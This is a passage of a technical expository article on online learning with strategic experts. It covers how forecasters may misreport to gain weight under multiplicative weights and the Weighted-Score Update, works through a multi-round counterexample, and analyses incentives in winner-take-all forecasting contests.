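# Myopic and forward-looking strategic experts in repeated online learning

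## How a learner weighs expert advice, and what the experts may want

Prediction with expert advice is a standard problem in online learning, the part of machine learning that studies algorithms that make repeated decisions as data arrive. A learner forecasts a sequence of yes-or-no events. Before each event, it hears forecasts from a fixed group of experts and then makes its own. It keeps a weight for each expert and, after seeing each outcome, shifts weight toward those whose forecasts turn out well. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to do this so that the learner ends up, on average, about as accurate as the best expert in the group, without knowing beforehand who that is.

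Many real experts have a stake in the result, although the classical theory treats them as sources of numbers with none. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses FiveThirtyEight as its running example. This website combined election polls into one forecast, weighted each pollster partly by past accuracy and published the ratings, so a low rating could lose a pollster later business. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) adds the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that scored its members and rewarded the top 2% with perks such as paid conference travel. When weight brings money or standing, an expert may look for the report that will earn him the most weight, and that report may differ from what he believes.

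What an expert wants depends on how far ahead he looks. A myopic expert cares only about his weight in the next round. A forward-looking expert also considers later rounds, and may care about his weight in all of them or only about who ranks first at the end. An algorithm that gives a myopic expert no reason to lie can still give a forward-looking expert a reason to do so.

### The protocol

There are $N$ experts and $T$ rounds. Each round runs as follows.

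1. Each expert $i$ forms a belief $b_{i,t}$, his probability that the event of round $t$ will happen, and gives the learner a report $r_{i,t}$, which need not equal the belief.
2. The learner makes its own forecast. It either draws one expert at random, each with probability equal to his weight, and repeats that expert's report, or it averages all the reports using the weights.
3. The event happens (outcome 1) or does not (outcome 0).
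4. The learner charges each report a loss, a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the distance between report and outcome, and bears the loss on its own forecast.
5. The learner moves weight from experts with high losses to experts with low ones.

The learner follows expert $i$ in round $t$ with probability $\pi_{i,t}$, called the expert's weight. The weights in each round sum to 1.

The best-known rule for step 5 is multiplicative weights. The learner multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, then divides by the total so the weights sum to 1. Suppose two experts start with weight 0.5 each and report 0.7 and 0.4, and the event happens. Under quadratic loss, the squared distance between report and outcome, their losses are 0.09 and 0.36. With $\eta=0.5$, the products are 0.4775 and 0.41, and dividing by their total gives new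 weights of about 0.54 and 0.46. A learner that averaged the reports forecast 0.55 and lost 0.2025, while one that drew an expert at random lost 0.225 in expectation. Averaging never gives a higher expected loss than drawing at random when the loss function is convex, as quadratic loss is.

All this assumes full information, meaning the learner sees every expert's report each round. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the report of the expert it chose. Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, give a natural example. A forecasting agency hires one forecaster per event for a fixed fee, say $1,000, and the forecaster uses the money to research the event, forms a belief and reports it. The agency doesn't pay the other forecasters, and they report nothing. It learns how good its chosen forecaster was but has to guess how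 good the others would have been.

### Regret

The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single expert who did best over all $T$ rounds. A learner can therefore have low regret but high loss if all the experts are bad. An algorithm is no-regret when its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that regret per round goes to zero.

The learning rate governs this. For the randomised version of multiplicative weights, with losses between 0 and 1, the classical guarantee is that the learner's expected loss is at most $(1+\eta)L_i + \ln N/\eta$ for every expert $i$, where $L_i$ is that expert's total loss. Since $L_i$ cannot exceed $T$, regret is at most

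$$\eta T + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}.$$

A large $\eta$ makes the learner overreact to luck (the first term), and a small one makes it slow to abandon bad experts (the second). The two terms balance at $\eta=\sqrt{\ln N/T}$, where the bound becomes $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round; with a million rounds it is about 3,035, or 0.003 per round. Bandit feedback makes the task harder because the learner hears from one expert instead of $N$, and the usual algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) nearly matches that rate for experts who care only about the next round, with a bound of order $\sqrt{NT\log T}$.

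These guarantees compare the learner with the experts' reports. If the experts shade their reports, the learner may keep up with the best reporter and still do far worse than the best expert's private beliefs would have allowed. So the literature on strategic experts uses belief regret instead:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\hat r_t,o_t)\;-\;\min_i\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(b_{i,t},o_t),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the learner's forecast and $o_t$ the outcome. The learner cannot compute this quantity, because it never sees a belief. Proofs about belief regret therefore need some argument that reports stay close to beliefs. The cleanest one is that the algorithm is truthful, meaning that reporting one's belief is an optimal strategy. When the experts then report honestly, regret and belief regret are the same number.

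### Proper losses, and why they do not settle the matter

Suppose first that an expert simply wants a low expected loss. Whether he is honest depends on the loss function. Take an expert who believes the event has probability 0.7, under quadratic loss. If he reports 0.7, he expects to lose $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. If he exaggerates to 0.9, he expects $0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.81=0.25$. In general a report $r$ costs an expert with belief $b$

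$$b(1-r)^2+(1-b)r^2=b(1-b)+(r-b)^2,$$

and the second term vanishes only at $r=b$. A loss with this property, that its expected value is lowest at the honest report, is proper.

The absolute loss $|r-o|$ is not proper. The same expert's expected loss is $0.7-0.4r$, which is lowest at $r=1$, so he does best to report certainty. That gives him an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.42 if he reports his true belief of 0.7.

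The idea that experts might choose their reports to gain weight is older than the online-learning literature. Bayarri and DeGroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied a decision maker who updates experts' weights by Bayes-like reasoning on their predictions, and asked what an expert should report to get the largest weight. They gave no guarantee for the decision maker over time. Roughgarden and Schrijvers considered both the experts' incentives and the learner's guarantees. In their model the learner keeps unnormalised weights, which do not have to sum to 1, and multiplies each by a factor $f(r,o)$ that depends only on that expert's own report and the outcome. The expert wants the largest expected weight after the update, so he picks the report that maximises the expected value of $f$. Such an algorithm is therefore truthful exactly when $f$ is a proper scoring rule, which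 is a proper loss with its sign reversed so that higher values are better. For quadratic loss, the usual factor $1-\eta\ell$ already meets this condition.

Absolute loss was the hard case, and it mattered in practice because FiveThirtyEight then rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. Under the standard update, an expert who believes 0.49 reports 0 and one who believes 0.51 reports 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct a sequence on which the deterministic learner loses about four times as much as the best expert's beliefs would have. With honest experts, the worst factor is close to two. A proper update lowers the factor for selfish experts to $2+\sqrt2$, about 3.41, and a randomised variant lowers it to 2.62. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the algorithm, no randomised algorithm of this kind reaches zero regret per round against selfish experts with absolute loss. Since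 then, work on strategic experts has mostly kept to proper losses.

An expert's raw weight after many rounds is his starting weight times a product of factors, one per round. If he thinks the events are independent, the expected product is the product of the expected factors, and when $f$ is proper, he maximises each expected factor by reporting honestly. A forward-looking expert who wants a large raw weight fifty rounds from now therefore has the same reason to be honest as a myopic expert who looks only one round ahead.

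Freeman and colleagues argued that an expert's influence depends on his weight relative to the others'. If every expert's raw weight doubles, no expert's influence on the learner's forecast changes, so none should be better off. They therefore assume that each expert maximises his normalised weight, which is the probability that the learner follows him. For example, if a forecasting agency pays a fixed fee, a forecaster's expected income next round is the fee times the probability that the agency hires him. Most later work has used the same assumption.

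A proper loss is no longer enough to make honest reporting optimal, because the expert's share now depends on how the others fare. Freeman and colleagues show this with multiplicative weights and quadratic loss, in an example where expert 1 believes the event has probability 0.5 and all the others report 0. With three experts, equal starting weights and $\eta=0.3$, each rival loses 1 if the event happens, which cuts his raw weight to 0.7 and the rival total to 1.4. If it does not happen, the rival total stays at 2. By reporting 0.5, expert 1 gets raw weight 0.925 either way, which is a share of 0.398 if the event happens and 0.316 if it does not. At that report, a small increase in his raw weight raises his share by about 0.26 times the increase if the event happens, but only 0.23 times if it does not, because the rival total is larger. He therefore gains by reporting slightly more than he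 believes, and his best report is about 0.523.

An expert gains very little by misreporting, about 0.00004 in expected weight. He may lose more than that, because to find the best report he has to work out what his rivals will say and how the update works, which takes effort he could have put into the forecast. Freeman and colleagues found an update that removes the incentive to misreport for an expert who looks one round ahead. The incentive is much stronger in contests with a single winner, because they reward gambling.

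### What an expert may want

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, wrote down an objective wide enough to hold nearly every motive in this literature. In round $t$, expert $i$ places a value $c_{i,t}(s)\ge 0$ on having the learner follow him in each later round $s$, with at least one value positive, and he chooses his reports to maximise his expectation of

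$$\sum_{s=t+1}^{T+1} c_{i,t}(s)\,\pi_{i,s}.$$

The sum runs to $T+1$ because the learner makes one more selection after the last outcome. Without that selection, the expert's report in round $T$ would not affect anything the expert cares about. The familiar types of expert correspond to particular choices of the values.

| Expert | Value $c_{i,t}(s)$ in round $t$ of a later round $s$ |
|---|---|
| Myopic | 1 for $s=t+1$, otherwise 0 |
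| Discounting | $\gamma^{\,s-t}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 |
| Total-selection | 1 for every later round |
| Final-selection | 1 for $s=T+1$, otherwise 0 |

A forecaster who collects a fee every time the agency hires him is a total-selection expert, or a discounting one if he prefers money sooner. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the present value of a payoff of 1 received one round later. With $\gamma=0.9$, a selection ten rounds ahead is worth about 0.35 of an immediate one, and a selection twenty rounds ahead about 0.12. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is ten rounds. A forecaster in a tournament with one prize at the end is a final-selection expert. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) adopt this objective in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* and call such a forecaster the "all's well that ends well" expert.

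Because the values carry the index $t$ as well as $s$, an expert's priorities may change from round to round. In each round he plans his reports for all the remaining rounds using that round's values, so a later plan may contradict an earlier one. Suppose he values a selection $k$ rounds away at $1/(1+k)$, and a misreport in round 9 would cut his weight in round 10 by 0.010 and raise it in round 11 by 0.012. In round 1, he values selection in round 11 at 0.91 times selection in round 10, so he plans to misreport. By round 9 that ratio has fallen to two thirds, and he no longer wants to. The myopic expert is an extreme case, because in round 1 he has no preference about his report in round 2.

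Exponential discounting, which applies a constant rate, is a consistent preference, like those of the total-selection and final-selection experts. Frongillo and colleagues count it as inconsistent because the value $\gamma^{s-t}$ of a given round changes as the round comes nearer. But the values of all later rounds change by the same factor, so the ratio between any two stays the same and the expert has no reason to depart from his earlier plan.

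### One target round at a time

An algorithm designer who does not know what the experts want would like honesty to be optimal for every choice of values. This requirement reduces to conditions on single-target experts, who each care about their weight in one later round $s$ and no other. Freeman and colleagues used such experts to define truthfulness for forward-looking experts: for every current round $t$ and every later round $s$, whatever has happened so far and whatever the rivals will report, an expert maximises his expected weight in round $s$ by reporting his beliefs in all the rounds from $t$ to $s-1$.

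The claim is that an algorithm is truthful for every expert with the objective above if and only if it is truthful for every single-target expert. One direction is immediate, since a single-target expert is one of the experts on the list, with value 1 on round $s$ and 0 elsewhere. For the other, fix the round $t$, the history and the rivals' future reports. Let $V_s(r)$ be the expert's expected weight in round $s$ if he follows the plan of reports $r$, and let $b$ be the honest plan. Truthfulness for single targets says that $V_s(b)\ge V_s(r)$ for every $s$ and every $r$. Multiply each inequality by $c_{i,t}(s)$, which is not negative, and add them up:

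$$\sum_s c_{i,t}(s)\,V_s(b)\;\ge\;\sum_s c_{i,t}(s)\,V_s(r).$$

So the honest plan is optimal for the weighted sum, because the same plan is best for every target and the expert never has to trade one round against another. The argument also covers experts whose values shift over time, since it applies afresh in each round with the expert's current values. If honesty is strictly best for each target, then any plan with a lie before the last round the expert cares about is strictly worse than the honest one.

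The equivalence applies to the whole family of experts and implies less about any one member. For example, if a misreport lowers an expert's weight in round 4 by 0.02 and raises it in round 5 by 0.01, with no other effect, a total-selection expert will not make it, but an expert who targets round 5 will. An algorithm can therefore be truthful for total-selection experts and fail for others. Similarly, a proof that it works for experts who look one round ahead covers only the targets with $s=t+1$.

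The definition also depends on what the expert believes about the events and the other experts. In the version used by Freeman and colleagues and by Frongillo and colleagues, he believes the events are independent, keeps his beliefs fixed whatever the others report, and takes his rivals' future reports as given, so nobody reacts to him. Komiyama and colleagues relax this slightly by letting him think that his rivals' reports carry information about the outcome of the same round, as long as he regards different rounds as independent. Neither version covers rivals who respond to his record, or an expert who revises his beliefs after hearing his rivals' reports.

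The equivalence has a practical meaning for an expert who wants to be selected after the final round $T$. If an algorithm is truthful whichever round's selection an expert is targeting, it would remain truthful as a contest even if the organiser stopped it after any earlier round and gave the prize to whomever the algorithm selected next. Komiyama and colleagues base their definition of an algorithm with a flexible stopping time on this property, which is considerably stronger than truthfulness for experts who care only about the next round's selection.

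## The Weighted-Score Update: truthful for the next round, not for the round after

Freeman and colleagues call their algorithm the Weighted-Score Update, and they took it from betting. In a wagering mechanism, each participant reports a probability for an event and stakes some money on the report, and the organiser shares out the pot after the outcome. In 2008, Nicolas Lambert and colleagues designed a mechanism of this kind in which nobody can expect to gain by misreporting and the organiser always pays out exactly what he took in. If the stakes add up to 1, a participant with stake $m_i$ and loss $\ell_i$ receives

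$$m_i\Big(1-\ell_i+\sum_j m_j\ell_j\Big),$$

so he makes a profit when his loss is below the stake-weighted average. Freeman and colleagues noticed that a learner can run this bet in every round, with weight as the money. Each expert stakes his weight, and the payout is his weight in the next round.

The bet is too harsh if experts stake all their weight. Suppose ten experts have weight 0.1 each, and one misses completely (loss 1) while the other nine are exactly right (loss 0). His weight falls to $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. A second round like that leaves him with 0.0001, and he then needs about ten rounds in which he is perfect and everyone else misses completely to get back to 0.1. If he is the best expert, the learner gives him almost no weight for far too long. So each expert stakes only a fraction $\eta\le 1/2$ of his weight and keeps the rest.

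### The update and the myopic expert

With that change, the new weight is

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}\,\big(1-\eta(\ell_{i,t}-\bar\ell_t)\big),\qquad \bar\ell_t=\sum_j\pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}.$$

The new weight is the old weight times $1 - \eta g$, where $g$ is the expert's own loss minus the weighted average loss. With $\eta=0.1$, the bad round above lowers the expert's weight from 0.1 to 0.091. Multiplicative weights is similar, but it uses the expert's own loss instead of $g$ and then divides by the total weight. The Weighted-Score Update doesn't need that division because the gaps, weighted by the old weights, add up to zero, so the new weights already sum to 1.

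The missing division makes a myopic expert honest. The expert's own loss appears twice in the formula, once directly and once inside the average, where it counts in proportion to his weight. Collecting the two terms gives

$$\pi_{i,t+1}=\pi_{i,t}-\eta\,\pi_{i,t}(1-\pi_{i,t})\,\ell_{i,t}+\eta\,\pi_{i,t}\sum_{j\neq i}\pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}.$$

The expert's report affects only the middle term, which is his loss times a number fixed before the round begins, so that number does not depend on whether the event happens. His next weight is therefore linear in his loss, and he maximises its expected value by minimising his expected loss. With a proper loss, he does this by reporting his belief, whatever his rivals report and whatever has happened so far.

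In the earlier example with three equally weighted experts and $\eta=0.3$, multiplicative weights led an expert who believed the probability was 0.5 to report about 0.523. Under the Weighted-Score Update, each unit of his loss lowers his weight by $0.3\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac23\approx0.067$, whether or not the event happens. An honest report gives him an expected weight of 0.35, and reporting 0.523 instead lowers it by about 0.00004.

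A designer who wants this property has little choice about the form of the update. Mortazavi and colleagues observe that, among algorithms that compute the next weights from only the current weights, the reports and the outcome, the truthful ones are exactly the truthful wagering mechanisms whose payments are non-negative and add up to the stakes. They also point out that, when every expert has the same learning rate, the Weighted-Score Update matches ML-Prod, which Gaillard and colleagues published in 2014 without considering incentives. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* likewise considers only updates that are linear in the loss.

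### The price in regret

Honesty costs nothing in the worst-case bound. Let $L_t$ be the best expert's loss minus the weighted average in round $t$. His final weight is $\frac1N$ times the product of the factors $1-\eta L_t$, and it can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms, and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x\le\frac12$, gives

$$0\;\ge\;-\ln N-\eta\sum_t L_t-\eta^2\sum_t L_t^2 .$$

The sum of the $L_t$ is the negative of the learner's regret, and each $L_t^2$ is at most 1, so regret is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta T$. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{\ln N/T}$ makes this $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, the same bound as for multiplicative weights. Because the algorithm is truthful for myopic experts, the bound also holds for belief regret when all the experts are myopic.

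The proof assumes that the learner knows $T$ when it chooses $\eta$. A learner that does not know $T$ can guess a horizon, double the guess each time play runs past it, and restart from equal weights with a smaller $\eta$. This multiplies the bound by about 3.4. A report in the last round before a restart does not affect any expert's next weight, so a myopic expert is indifferent between honest reporting and misreporting in that round.

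Under quadratic loss, Hedge, the exponential form of multiplicative weights, has regret of order $\ln N$ when the learner averages the reports, and this bound does not grow with $T$. Freeman and colleagues had no comparable bound for the Weighted-Score Update and left open whether any truthful algorithm has one.

The regret bound is worse under bandit feedback, of order $T^{2/3}(N\ln N)^{1/3}$. The learner sees only the chosen expert's loss, so it estimates the losses by dividing that one by the probability of choosing the expert and entering zero for everyone else. These estimates are correct on average, but they can be very large and push weights below zero, so the learner mixes a small uniform share into its selection probabilities. A myopic expert is still honest, because the experts cannot influence the uniform share and the update remains linear in the estimated loss. Freeman and colleagues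 hoped that a tighter analysis would improve the bound, since the algorithm did much better in their experiments. Mortazavi and colleagues showed that the exponent cannot be improved. For any setting of the learning rate and the uniform share, there is a loss sequence on which regret grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, because the best expert's estimated loss varies widely for a constant fraction of the rounds and he still finishes ahead.

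### The counterexample

The argument for honesty covers one round, and Freeman and colleagues give an example in which it fails over two rounds. In it, two experts start with equal weights. Expert 1 believes that the first event has probability 0.7 and the second 0.6. Expert 2 believes and reports probabilities of 0.4 for the first and 0 for the second. Expert 1 knows what expert 2 will report and cares only about his own weight after both rounds.

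Let $w$ be expert 1's weight and let $d$ be his rival's loss minus his own, so that $d$ is positive when he does better. With two experts, the update reduces to

$$w'=w+\eta\,w(1-w)\,d .$$

Starting from $\frac12$, his weight after the first round is $\frac12+\frac\eta4 d_1$. The amount he can gain or lose in the second round depends on that weight through the factor

$$w(1-w)=\Big(\tfrac12+\tfrac\eta4 d_1\Big)\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac\eta4 d_1\Big)=\tfrac14-\tfrac{\eta^2}{16}d_1^2 .$$

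He regards the two events as independent, so the expected value of a product of $d_2$ with anything from the first round is the product of the expected values. His expected weight after two rounds is therefore

$$\frac12+\frac\eta4\big(E\,d_1+E\,d_2\big)-\frac{\eta^3}{16}\,E\,d_2\;E\,d_1^2 .$$

Honest reporting maximises the first part, which contains only expected losses. The problem comes from the last term, which contains the expected square of $d_1$.

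In the second round he has only one more weight to think about, so he is in the position of a myopic expert and reports 0.6. If the event happens, his rival loses 1 and he loses 0.16; if it does not, his rival loses nothing and he loses 0.36. So $d_2$ is 0.84 or $-0.36$, with expected value 0.36. In the first round, an honest report of 0.7 makes $d_1$ equal to 0.27 with probability 0.7 and $-0.33$ with probability 0.3. Its expected value is 0.09 and its expected square is 0.0837. Honesty in both rounds thus gives him

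$$0.5+0.1125\,\eta-0.00188325\,\eta^3 .$$

### Why a little dishonesty pays

In the second round he expects to gain $0.36\,\eta\,w(1-w)$. The factor $w(1-w)$ is largest at $w=\frac12$, because he has little to stake when his weight is low and his rival has little to lose when it is high. The factor is also concave, so its average over two different weights is lower than its value at the average weight. An expert who expects to win the second round therefore prefers to enter it with a predictable weight, and he will give up a little expected weight to get one.

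He can do this by moving his report towards his rival's. If both report the same number, they have the same loss and neither weight moves. More generally, if he reports $r$ and his rival reports $a$, the two possible values of $d_1$ are $2(r-a)$ apart, so with belief $b$ the variance of $d_1$ is

$$4b(1-b)(r-a)^2 .$$

Here that is $0.84\,(r-0.4)^2$. Suppose he reports $0.7+x$. The shift adds $x^2$ to his expected loss, so $E\,d_1$ falls from 0.09 to $0.09-x^2$. For small $x$, the expected square of $d_1$ changes by about $0.504\,x$, so it falls if $x$ is negative. Putting both into the formula, his expected final weight changes by about

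$$-\frac\eta4\,x^2-0.01134\,\eta^3\,x .$$

The expert loses an amount quadratic in the shift and gains an amount linear in it, so a small enough shift towards his rival benefits him at any learning rate. The best shift is $x\approx-0.023\,\eta^2$, for a net gain of about $0.00013\,\eta^5$. Any shift towards his rival of less than twice that size is better than reporting truthfully.

The expert still has an incentive to misreport if he also cares about his weight after the first round. If he values his weights after the first and second rounds equally, the quadratic cost counts twice and the benefit once, so his best shift is half what it would be if he cared only about his weight after the second. With discount factor $\gamma$, his best shift is $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ times that full amount, so the incentive disappears only when $\gamma=0$, the myopic case.

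### Checking the printed figures

Freeman and colleagues show the violation with one particular misreport, 0.699, and two of the figures they print are wrong. Their expression for honest reporting has the right coefficients but puts $\eta^2$ where the last term should have $\eta^3$. For the misreport they print

$$0.5+0.112499944\,\eta-0.0018719238\,\eta^3 .$$

Moving the report by 0.001 adds 0.000001 to the expected loss and lowers the coefficient of $\eta$ by a quarter of that amount. The coefficient should therefore be 0.11249975. The cubic coefficient matches a direct calculation to eight decimal places.

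The mistake changes the range of learning rates at which reporting 0.699 beats honesty. With the printed coefficient, it does so for $\eta$ above 0.0703, the paper's stated threshold. With the corrected one, it does so only above about 0.149. The theorem still holds, because it needs only one case in which a lie beats honesty, and the paper notes that a report between 0.699 and 0.7 does so at smaller learning rates. The table gives the results of a direct calculation.

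| $\eta$ | Best first report | Gain over honesty | Gain from reporting 0.699 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69994 | $4.0\times10^{-11}$ | $-1.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.69977 | $1.3\times10^{-9}$ | $-1.4\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.2 | 0.69910 | $4.1\times10^{-8}$ | $4.1\times10^{-8}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.69441 | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ |

Even at the largest learning rate the algorithm allows, the expert's expected final weight rises only from 0.556015 to 0.556019. With 10,000 rounds and two experts, the recommended $\eta$ is about 0.008, and his best shift is less than two millionths.

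### How large the violation can be

Freeman and colleagues call the gain in their examples negligible. Even with forward-looking experts, they expect their update to work better in practice than the lottery algorithm, their truthful alternative, which had higher regret on their football data. But their examples show only that violations exist, not that they are always small. They leave open whether the update can sometimes create larger incentives to misreport, or whether it satisfies some notion of $\varepsilon$-incentive compatibility, meaning that no expert can ever gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by lying.

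For two rounds and two equally weighted experts, the algebra above settles the matter. The best shift is about

$$-\eta^2\,b_1(1-b_1)(b_1-a_1)(b_2-a_2)^2,$$

where $b_1,b_2$ are the expert's beliefs and $a_1,a_2$ his rival's reports. It is largest when he is certain of the second event, his rival is certain of the opposite, and in the first round he believes $\frac23$ while his rival reports 0. Then the shift is about $0.15\,\eta^2$ and the gain about $0.0055\,\eta^5$. At $\eta=0.5$, he reports 0.63 instead of 0.667 and gains 0.0002. The shift is always towards the rival, because an expert who disagrees with his rival always expects to do better than him in the second round, by $(b_2-a_2)^2$.

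More rounds make the incentive stronger. Let $V(w)$ be the final weight that expert 1 expects if he leaves the first round with weight $w$, and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be his weights after that round if the event does or does not happen. Setting the derivative of his expected final weight to zero gives his best first report $r$:

$$\frac{r}{1-r}=\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{V'(w_1)}{V'(w_0)} .$$

The expert multiplies the odds he believes in by the ratio of $V'$, the value to him of a little extra weight, in the two cases. A myopic expert has $V'=1$ everywhere and reports honestly. With a single round to come, $V'$ is nearly constant and the odds hardly change. With many rounds to come that he expects to win, $V$ is strongly curved, because he will end up with most of the weight either way and extra weight matters mainly in the case where he starts behind.

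Take the first round of the same example, with $\eta=0.1$, and suppose that 20 more rounds follow in which expert 1 is certain that the event will happen and his rival reports 0. His best first report is then about 0.690, compared with 0.69977 in the original example at the same learning rate, so the shift is more than 40 times as large. The gain is still only about 0.000001. As the number of such rounds grows, the shift levels off near $0.13\,\eta$, so it is proportional to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$.

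Whether such shifts would hurt the learner depends on how they scale with $\eta$ in general. Under quadratic loss, moving a report by some amount changes its loss by at most twice that amount. If no expert had reason to move a report by more than a constant times $\eta$, the shifts would add at most order $\eta T$ to belief regret over $T$ rounds, which is $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ at the recommended learning rate. Belief regret would then keep the same order as with honest experts. The 20-round example is consistent with such a limit, but it has only two experts and a very simple future, so it does not show that the limit holds for larger groups or for rivals whose accuracy changes over time.

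The argument about belief regret needs experts' reports to stay close to their beliefs. $\varepsilon$-incentive compatibility doesn't ensure this, because it only limits how much an expert can gain by lying. Frongillo and colleagues point out that a designer can make that gain small by mixing in uniform selection. For example, if the learner used the Weighted-Score Update for 1% of its selections and picked an expert at random for the rest, every gain from misreporting would shrink a hundredfold, but each expert's best report would be exactly as far from his belief as before. Frongillo and colleagues prove that reports do stay close to beliefs under multiplicative weights with a small learning rate.

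No later paper seems to have found the Weighted-Score Update's largest violation of truthfulness over multiple rounds, or its belief regret when the experts plan ahead. Work on forward-looking experts has moved to other algorithms, and Komiyama and colleagues, who wanted exact truthfulness at every horizon, based their mechanism on lotteries.

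## Winner-take-all contests: an expert who cares only about the final selection

Most forecasting contests use a simpler rule than any weight update. The organiser scores every forecast, adds up each contestant's scores and gives the prize to the contestant with the highest total, breaking ties at random. A contestant who cares only about the prize is a final-selection expert, whose weight after the last round is 1 if he wins and 0 if he does not.

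The usual score is 1 minus the quadratic loss, so the contestant with the lowest total loss has the highest score. If the organiser paid each contestant his score, they would all report honestly. But in a winner-take-all contest, a contestant gains nothing from coming second and nothing extra from winning by a wide margin, so he maximises his probability of finishing first, even if that raises his expected loss. The exponential form of multiplicative weights approaches winner-take-all selection as the learning rate grows. With a small learning rate, it smooths the jump in selection probability from 0 to 1 enough to keep reports close to beliefs.

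### A single event

Frongillo and colleagues give an example with three forecasters and one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice loses 0.25 whatever happens. Bob loses only 0.01 if the event happens, and Charlie loses only 0.01 if it doesn't, so one of them always beats her, although each has a higher expected loss of 0.41. Alice can win only by reporting above 0.9 or below 0.1, and any such report wins with probability one half. Frongillo and colleagues have her report 0 or 1, but reporting 0.91 is enough, and it raises her expected loss from 0.25 to 0.418.

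Bob now never wins, so he has a reason to go beyond 0.91, and Alice then has a reason to go beyond him. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that when all contestants share one belief and there are enough of them, every equilibrium in fixed reports has everyone reporting 0 or 1. For one event, "enough" means more than $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability of the less likely outcome. Suppose 100 contestants all believe that an event has probability 0.7. In equilibrium, 70 of them report 1 and 30 report 0, so the average report is 0.7 and each contestant has a 1% chance of the prize.

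With several events, $q$ is the probability of the least likely sequence of outcomes. For just ten independent events with even chances, the theorem requires more than 1,024 contestants, so it does not cover most contests with dozens of questions.

Contestants usually disagree, and then they exaggerate in the direction of their own beliefs. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who believe that an event has probability 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever it does happen, which she thinks has probability 0.8. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) had already found that forecasters who receive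 a proper score and also value beating a rival typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. It also showed how a decision maker can correct for this, which presumably requires some idea of how much each forecaster wants to win.

### Standing and the rounds left

When a contest runs over many weeks and the organiser publishes the scores, the best report also depends on who is ahead. Suppose one event remains, and a forecaster believes it has probability 0.5. His total loss is 0.05 higher than that of a rival who will report 0.5. If he reports honestly, they both lose 0.25 and he finishes second. To win, he needs a loss below 0.20 on this event. If the event happens, any report $r$ above about 0.553 achieves this, because $(1-r)^2<0.20$. Such a report therefore gives him a 0.5 chance of winning, by his own estimate. Reporting 0.56 adds only 0.0036 to his expected loss.

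If the expert is behind by $D$, the threshold is $1-\sqrt{0.25-D}$, which is 0.613 for $D=0.10$ and 0.776 for $D=0.20$. If he is more than 0.25 behind, he cannot win with any report.

The leader has the opposite incentive. Suppose she believes that the last event has probability 0.8, while her rival will report 0.5 and is 0.05 behind. If she reports 0.8 and the event doesn't happen, her loss is 0.64 and her rival's is 0.25, so he wins the contest. If she also reports 0.5, their losses are equal and she is certain to win. Any report between about 0.452 and 0.548 also guarantees her a win. She therefore shifts her report by at least 0.25, about five times as far as the trailing forecaster had to, and the organiser never receives her better information.

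The leader can copy a rival only if she knows what he will report. If they report simultaneously, she wants to match his report and he wants to differ from hers, so no pair of fixed reports is stable and each has to be unpredictable.

The trailing forecaster can take smaller risks when more rounds are left. Suppose each remaining event has an even chance of happening, he knows this, and his rival always reports 0.5. If he reports $0.5+x$, he gains $x-x^2$ on his rival when the event happens and falls $x+x^2$ further behind when it doesn't. With three rounds left and a deficit of 0.05, he can play as follows.

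1. He reports 0.553. If the event happens, he is ahead, and he copies his rival from then on.
2. If it doesn't, he is about 0.106 behind, and he reports 0.621. If this event happens, he is ahead and copies.
3. If it doesn't, he is about 0.241 behind, and he reports 0.95.

He fails only if all three events fail to happen, so he wins with probability $\frac78$, although he knows nothing that his rival doesn't. Many more rounds would help him only slightly. Let $M$ be his lead, negative while he is behind. For any shift $x$, one round multiplies the expected value of $e^{2M}$ by

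$$e^{-2x^2}\cosh 2x\;\le\;1 .$$

That expected value therefore never exceeds its initial value, $e^{-2D}$. Winning requires $M\ge0$, so $e^{2M}\ge1$, and his probability of winning is therefore at most $e^{-2D}$ however many rounds remain. This bound is about 0.90 for a deficit of 0.05, 0.37 for a deficit of 0.5 and 0.14 for a deficit of 1. With a deficit of 0.5, he cannot win if only one round remains, but he may be able to if more remain.

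The leader's range of safe reports is an instance of a general problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest rule can make honesty strictly better than every other report. If the rivals' reports are fixed, a contestant's report determines the set of outcome sequences on which he wins. With $T$ events there are $2^T$ possible sequences, so there are finitely many such sets but infinitely many reports, and two different reports must win on the same set. A contestant who believes one of them loses nothing by submitting the other. A strictly truthful contest therefore has to choose the winner partly by chance, as lotteries over events do.

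### Longer contests

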